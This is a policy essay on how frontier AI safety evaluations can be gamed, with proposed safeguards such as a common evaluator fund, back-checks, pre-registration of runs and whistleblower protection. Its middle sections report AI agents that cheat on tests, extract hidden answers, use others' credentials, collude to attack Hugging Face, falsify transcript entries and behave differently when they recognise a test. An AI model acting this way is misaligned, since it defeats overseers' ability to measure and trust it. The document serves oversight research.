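A model version that wins more votes on Arena may not be better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts. A model trained with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons, and one trained with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. The Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard doesn't represent the live leaderboard, because it has only 500 prompts and uses a model as judge.

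Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. The dispute concerns a popularity ranking, not a safety test, and is not evidence that anyone has reported safety results in this way.

The arithmetic still applies to safety tests. Suppose the limit for dangerous virology answers is 65 per cent and Heron's true score is 68 per cent. With a standard error of 3 points, Heron has about a 16 per cent chance of passing one test by luck. If the developer can commission 27 tests with different questions and keep the failures private, it has about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, and the report it publishes could be accurate in every detail.

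### Safety scores that follow general ability

A developer can also get a better safety score just by making its model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that the two often rose together. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

A model can also score better on safety because it is less capable. In the joint exercise on agents in nine languages, one model may have looked safer in Farsi because it was worse at following an attacker's instructions. In either case, the score partly measures something other than safety.

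Since then, developers have questioned whether simple safety scores predict how a model behaves with real users. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss problems that appear as a conversation develops.

Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI now monitors models during training and use and gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Those agents found models that had used someone else's credentials to finish a task, or had invented records without telling the user. Such searches help find problems, but RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' access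 and resources and don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

### When the model cheats

A model can score highly in a way the test's designers didn't intend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, calls this cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. A model can cheat in this sense even if nobody at its developer wanted it to.

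METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

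| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Leaving it out removes several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

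If a government required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under one rule and above it under the other two. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but it based this on long-term trends and other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR reported that this did not change its conclusions.

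Cheating doesn't always change a score much. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in a test of web research by unintended routes. When Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and ran those questions again, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

Both examples come from capability tests. They also give some evidence about safety, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules when a task is difficult.

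### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

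OpenAI first said that its agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. But in August, after an independent investigation, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

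The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had mistakenly given impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. So they searched for a way to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of that search. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task.

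Under this explanation, stricter protection of the answers would not have removed the agents' motive to cheat, because a faulty test had given them a goal they could not reach any other way.

The investigation also casts doubt on the usual defence against cheating, reading the transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had falsified entries. The changes were small, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick the automatic scorer, not a person. But someone who read only the transcripts could have been misled about what the agents did.

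Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI then built a safety test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model stays within its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, so it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

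Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to its August 2026 risk report.

### Honest defects

The impossible tasks in OpenAI's cybersecurity test were a mistake, not an attempt to influence a score. Ordinary benchmarks contain many such mistakes, and someone who sees only the score could take them for gaming.

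OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Many of the hidden tests were too strict. One rejected any repair that didn't include a function with a specific name, which was not in the instructions. Other tests checked for features that were not in the instructions.

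These 82 tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for its model, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores and miss tests that are too easy.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

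The best models had nevertheless solved 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only about 70 per cent were sound, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some of these passes may be innocent, since the engineers judged that the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was that their tests were too easy. But some models also gamed the benchmark by copying solutions from the software projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason.

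Both audits concern capability tests, but similar defects in a safety test could be dangerous. If correct answers to three in ten of Heron's virology questions were marked wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 70 per cent. A limit of 65 per cent would then stop very few models, and the developer would benefit without having done anything wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

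*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real conversations and programming sessions. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model rates the test record as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), the newest model scored highest.

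Chinese models went from almost never recognizing safety tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Neo Research, the laboratory behind the finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

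Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They also note that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests.

A model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

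#### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters little unless it changes how the model behaves. Three recent studies, which measured behavior rather than capabilities, found conflicting results about its effect.

In November 2026 OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models treated warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions, Infobae reported. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots in hazardous situations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, then repeated the trial with an added line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

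| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Arnesen | Test against real use | Models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points |
| *SayDo*, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Episodes where the model suspected a test against the others | Unsafe in 24% against 39% |
| peralice, for Claude Fable 5.2 | With the added line against without it | Cheated in 7% against 34% |
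| peralice, for Claude Fable 5.1 | With the added line against without it | Cheated in 53% against 57% |

Surprisingly, the models looked worse in the test than in real use. They mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test runs and in 5 to 23 per cent of the real sessions. Their interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The real sessions matched the test only approximately, so some of the gap between test and real use may have other causes.

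The robot study suggests the opposite, but its models seldom suspected a test. They did so in 19 per cent of the episodes that needed a single response and 6 per cent of the longer ones, and most of these cases came from one model. The difference may also reflect the scenes themselves, since those that looked most artificial were perhaps also the easiest to handle safely. Peralice's experiment avoids that problem by changing only one line, but peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier trials. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another 2026 study, by Knecht and colleagues, found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

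#### What happens to a passing result

Suppose Heron acts safely in 98 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 80 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 70 per cent of the test cases, its score will be

0.70 × 98 + 0.30 × 80 ≈ 93 per cent.

In real use, Heron might wrongly suspect a test in 10 per cent of cases. It would then act safely about 82 per cent of the time, so customers would see unsafe behaviour two and a half times as often as in the test. If recognising a test made Heron behave worse, as in OpenAI's study, the test would exaggerate the danger. Before release, the laboratory has no records of real use to show whether the test understates or exaggerates the danger, so it can't simply add a margin to the score.

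Some evaluators have decided that such results are not worth publishing. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scenarios included opportunities for blackmail. The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust that it would behave the same way in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator later refused to issue any assessment of another frontier model's alignment for a similar reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

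## Which safeguards could work for AI evaluations

Nobody has tested safeguards for AI evaluators in an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The case for these safeguards rests partly on evidence from other industries and partly on what has happened since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### A common fund for evaluators

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully once researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their readings. A public authority could do the same for frontier AI by collecting a levy from every developer, keeping a list of accredited evaluators, and drawing one at random to test a model such as Heron. The developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but couldn't choose the replacement.

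Developers could easily afford these audits. Suppose ten developers each need two audits a year at $2 million per audit, and a second institute repeats a fifth of the work. The total is $48 million a year, or $4.8 million per developer, which is about 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion.

Skilled people are harder to find. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. If the list has six evaluators and three do other business with Heron's developer, the draw is among the other three, and the developer can stay on good terms with all of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. This would make it harder to reward a lenient evaluator with a job, but it would also leave fewer experts available.

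A fund also wouldn't give the evaluator access to Heron. An evaluator who takes no money from the developer may still need its permission to examine the next model, and the developer could refuse after a harsh report. The authority therefore needs legal power to demand access, or at least to refuse a certificate without it.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible if attackers could exploit a finding,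 but it can also delay bad news until after a release.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition, that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well.

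The arrangement with METR, which began in October, is considerably stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared this to regulators' permanent inspectors in large banks. However, METR is there by agreement and lacks the legal powers that bank inspectors have.

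On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary widely, even within one company.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
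| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for a narrow review of chemical and biological risks | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

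An AI safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. METR's first task at OpenAI covers a single large training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work and calls the evaluators credible, but says that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

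Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Every common standard should require the same disclosure, because it costs nothing and lets readers see where the evaluator couldn't look. But Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI could still withhold it because the two sides haven't settled the terms.

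Embedded evaluators can find things that a laboratory in Toronto never would, such as a stronger version of Heron that only the developer's staff use. But they may become friendly with the people they assess. Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before. It would be safer for embedded evaluators to collect evidence and for a separate institute to decide whether Heron passes.

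### Back-checks by a second institute

Suppose the Toronto laboratory puts 200 dangerous questions to Heron and records 30 harmful answers as refusals. Japan's institute then repeats 40 of the questions, chosen at random after the laboratory has filed its results. The sample will contain about six of the false entries. Heron's answers vary a little between runs, so one mismatch would not show that the laboratory cheated. But random variation should make Heron look safer in some of the laboratory's entries and less safe in others, so six mismatches that all make it look safer would justify a full investigation.

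The second institute should first re-mark the laboratory's transcripts, which takes little work, and then run the questions again on its own copy of Heron. It should also use some methods of its own, because if both institutes allow only one attempt per question and neither improves its prompts, they will probably agree on a score that is much too low.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around all of the relevant safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Certifiers should therefore issue a certificate only after testers not chosen by the developer have checked the version that customers will get.

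Governments would pay for most back-checks through their institutes, or the common fund could reimburse them. The difficulty is keeping dangerous questions secret. Canada can share them with the UK through the Five Eyes, but it would need a separate agreement for Japan to do a back-check.

### New questions and changed conditions

Secret questions don't stay secret for long if the tests run on the developer's servers. Suppose an institute has 1,000 questions and draws 200 at random for each test. After five tests, the developer has received about 67 per cent of the 1,000. If the developer updated its model weekly and the institute tested each update, that would take five weeks.

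The institute could save the full test for major changes, run Heron on protected hardware, and retire questions after use. Replacing 200 questions at $500 each would cost $100,000, a modest addition to the cost of an audit. But few people can write good questions about dangerous biology, and fewer of them have security clearance.

A developer that fails an evaluation also needs a way to challenge faulty questions, since OpenAI found serious defects in many coding tasks that had seemed sound. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the test is secret, experts from another institute could review the disputed questions, and the developer could see them once they are retired.

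Varying the test conditions would address another weakness, which is that the harness affects a model's score. OpenAI also acknowledges this effect in its guidance on outside evaluations. An institute could keep one fixed set-up for the certificate and randomly change the prompts, tools and computing budget in a second round. European road tests for cars worked in a similar way alongside the laboratory test.

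Results from the varied round would be noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. So a small gap between the two rounds should lead to more tests, not a penalty.

Evaluators would learn most by comparing how Heron behaves in tests with how it behaves with customers, but they would need a sample of real conversations. Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data. The developer could run an agreed search over its own logs while an evaluator checks the search code and a sample of conversations from consenting users. The developer would pay for this, and it could still hide logs the evaluator didn't know about.

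### Registering every run in advance

A developer whose model is slightly over the limit could commission 27 tests and publish only the one that passed. Registering every test in advance would expose this. Before each run, the laboratory would record Heron's fingerprint, the test, the settings, the number of attempts and the pass rule in a log that nobody can alter. Afterwards, it would have to add the result or the reason the run stopped. Buyers could then see the 26 failures as well as the pass, and conclude that the model is probably over the limit.

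The best evidence for registering outcomes in advance comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Other research practices also changed over the period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

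Registering evaluation runs would be the cheapest safeguard, since a government institute could maintain the log with a small staff. But evaluators need to explore before the final test, and counting every trial prompt as a formal attempt would discourage good elicitation. The log could list exploratory and final runs separately, provided that nobody can reclassify a run after seeing its score.

Registration can't reveal a developer's private practice runs on questions it already has. Registration therefore works best with secret questions, because the developer then needs the laboratory for every attempt.

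### Protection for staff who speak up

Someone at Heron's developer may know that the company sent the laboratory a specially prepared version. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear makes evaluators' work harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

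Under OpenAI's current terms, if an employee contacts Apollo Research without advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. The limit on publishing has some merit, because an employee can be mistaken, and Apollo can still state publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But the requirement to involve OpenAI means the employee can't stay anonymous. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

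California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators. A common standard could require developers to allow private interviews and to waive confidentiality agreements for reports to an accredited evaluator. These measures would cost very little, but they fail if no employee knows about the problem, as when Heron recognises a test even though nobody planned for it to do so.

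### When does gaming stop paying?

A developer that weighs costs and benefits has no financial reason to game a test if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, F is the penalty, and G is the gain.

Suppose gaming the biological-weapons test lets Heron's developer release the model early and earn an extra $200 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter the developer.

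The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for larger providers of general-purpose models. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion. If that developer could gain $200 million by breaking the rules, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent, for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. If the Commission imposed only a quarter of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed 67 per cent. The Illinois fines for failing to get an audit, at most $3 million each, couldn't outweigh a $200 million gain even if punishment were certain.

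Several weak checks can together reach a 17 per cent chance of exposing the developer. Four independent checks with a 5 per cent chance each have a combined chance of about 18.5 per cent. The checks have to be different, because four laboratories that run the same flawed test will probably all miss the same thing.

#### Suspending the certificate

Suspending a developer's certificate increases the penalty without a larger fine. If a three-month suspension would cost the developer $1 billion in profit, the total penalty rises to $2.2 billion, and the chance of punishment needed for deterrence falls to about 9 per cent. A suspension can also take effect faster than a court case, and customers can go back to the last version that passed.

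The certifier may hesitate to order a suspension, however, if hospitals and banks depend on Heron, or if the developer is one of its few clients. Some suspensions should therefore be automatic, for example if the developer blocks a back-check or changes the weights without a retest. A suspension would have little effect on a model whose weights the developer has published.

Courts can add penalties, but they act slowly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case is about the company's conduct, not a gamed certificate, but a win for the state would make other developers take the threat of a penalty more seriously.

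Large penalties can also discourage honesty. A developer that discovers it accidentally trained its model on the test may keep quiet if reporting the mistake leads to the full fine. A much smaller fine for developers that report themselves would help, just as cooperating helped C-Quest avoid prosecution.

#### Liability for evaluators

An evaluator that invents results should lose its accreditation and pay for the damage. But no sensible laboratory would accept $2 million for a test if an honest mistake could leave it owing $1 billion. Under unlimited liability, the only evaluators left would be firms that write cautious reports full of exclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established best practice, while ensuring that victims still have someone to sue.

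A reasonable compromise would cap evaluators' liability for carelessness at several times their fee, remove the cap for deliberate falsehood, and leave the developer responsible for harm that Heron causes. Evaluators would buy insurance and pass the cost on to the fund.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers can also discourage developers from understating risks. It cites owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs to get cheaper insurance. But insurers know much more about storms than about misuse of AI, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies at once. An insurer that can't price the risk may exclude it from coverage, which would remove the incentive.

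### How far the comparison with trade goes

The Gujarat experiment covered hundreds of plants, but there may be only about ten frontier developers in the world, which is too few for a similar trial. Governments could instead randomise by test. For instance, they could assign evaluators through the fund for a random half of model versions, let developers choose for the rest, and back-check both groups. The small number of developers also helps, because institutes could back-check every major model rather than a sample.

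The shortage of evaluators is more troubling. METR helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. It probably knows more about both companies than any other outsider. But if METR tends to miss a kind of problem, the same mistake could affect both companies' results, and neither could easily find an equally experienced replacement.

A palm oil auditor can check that a company hasn't sold more certified oil than it bought. This check doesn't work for Heron, because its developer can answer any number of questions with the same weights. Evaluators can still compare registered test runs with the laboratory's query logs, or computing time with the developer's list of training runs. These comparisons can reveal a hidden test or model, but they can't show that Heron is safe.

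A forest certificate can last for years because forests change slowly, and auditors can usually publish what they find. Heron may change every week, and publishing a full account of its most dangerous answers could help an attacker. Both problems are reasons to rely on a few trusted government institutes rather than a large open market of certifiers, but countries without such an institute would then have to trust another country's.

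The hardest difference to overcome is that Heron may recognise the test. Grain is the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Volkswagen's cars did behave differently during tests, but engineers had written the software that made them do so, and an investigator could find it or persuade someone to admit to it. With Heron, there may be no such software and nobody to confess, and penalties cannot deter the behaviour if no one decided on it.

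AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect. A factory auditor cannot rerun a past day, but a laboratory can copy Heron exactly, run the copy thousands of times under different conditions, and record every word.

### A minimal scheme

Canada, France and Japan could combine the cheapest and most useful of these safeguards for Heron's biological-weapons test:

1. The governments agree on a method and publish a pass mark. Both expire after two years unless they renew them.
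2. A common fund draws the evaluator from a shared list and pays a fixed fee. The evaluator publishes any refusal of access.
3. The laboratory registers each run in advance. It uses mostly new, secret questions and repeats some under changed conditions.
4. An institute in a second country re-marks and repeats a random fifth of the test on the final configuration before anyone issues a certificate.
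5. Staff can speak privately to the evaluator and to the authority that runs the fund.
6. The certificate covers one fingerprint and configuration. After release, institutes buy access without warning, and the certificate lapses if the developer blocks a check or makes a listed change without a retest.

Suppose the developer first tries to influence the laboratory. It can't threaten to hire someone else next year, so it delays access to the version of the model without refusals and hints that it would cooperate more readily with a friendlier team. The laboratory publishes the delay, and the developer gets no certificate until it provides access. If the laboratory gives in and reports a weak test as a thorough one, the second institute could well get a higher score with better prompts. The scheme would be less reliable if both institutes depended on the developer's goodwill for other research.

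Next, the developer falsifies the record by sending the laboratory a safer model under the name Heron 2.1. The laboratory reports its results honestly, and the back-check on the same model agrees with them. The fraud will be discovered only if someone compares the fingerprint with the model on the customer servers, if unannounced purchases reveal different behaviour, or if an employee reports it. Protected hardware would make the fingerprint comparison much more reliable, but until every server has it, a switch to a closely related model could go unnoticed for months.

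The third attempt to game certification happens before any test. The developer's experts persuade the committee to allow only one try per question, although a real attacker could make a hundred. Every later safeguard then works as designed but confirms a misleading pass, as honest audits did for carbon projects with inflated baselines. The best defence is to publish who employs each committee member, have independent experts try to beat the method before governments adopt it, and reconsider it when it expires. It is easier to stop a developer from shopping for an easier country, because the three governments accept only certificates issued under their own method and the register lists earlier failures. But governments that want the developer's investment may choose a lenient pass mark themselves, and the scheme has no way to overrule them.

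Finally, the developer trains Heron to refuse the published sample questions and thousands of variations on them. Heron refuses 99 per cent of the samples but only 81 per cent of the new secret questions. The laboratory reports the lower figure, which is below the pass mark, and investigates the gap. If the training has instead taught Heron to recognise anything that resembles a test, Heron may refuse 99 per cent of both sets and get its certificate. The unannounced purchases might then reveal the problem, if the buyers' requests look like those of real customers.
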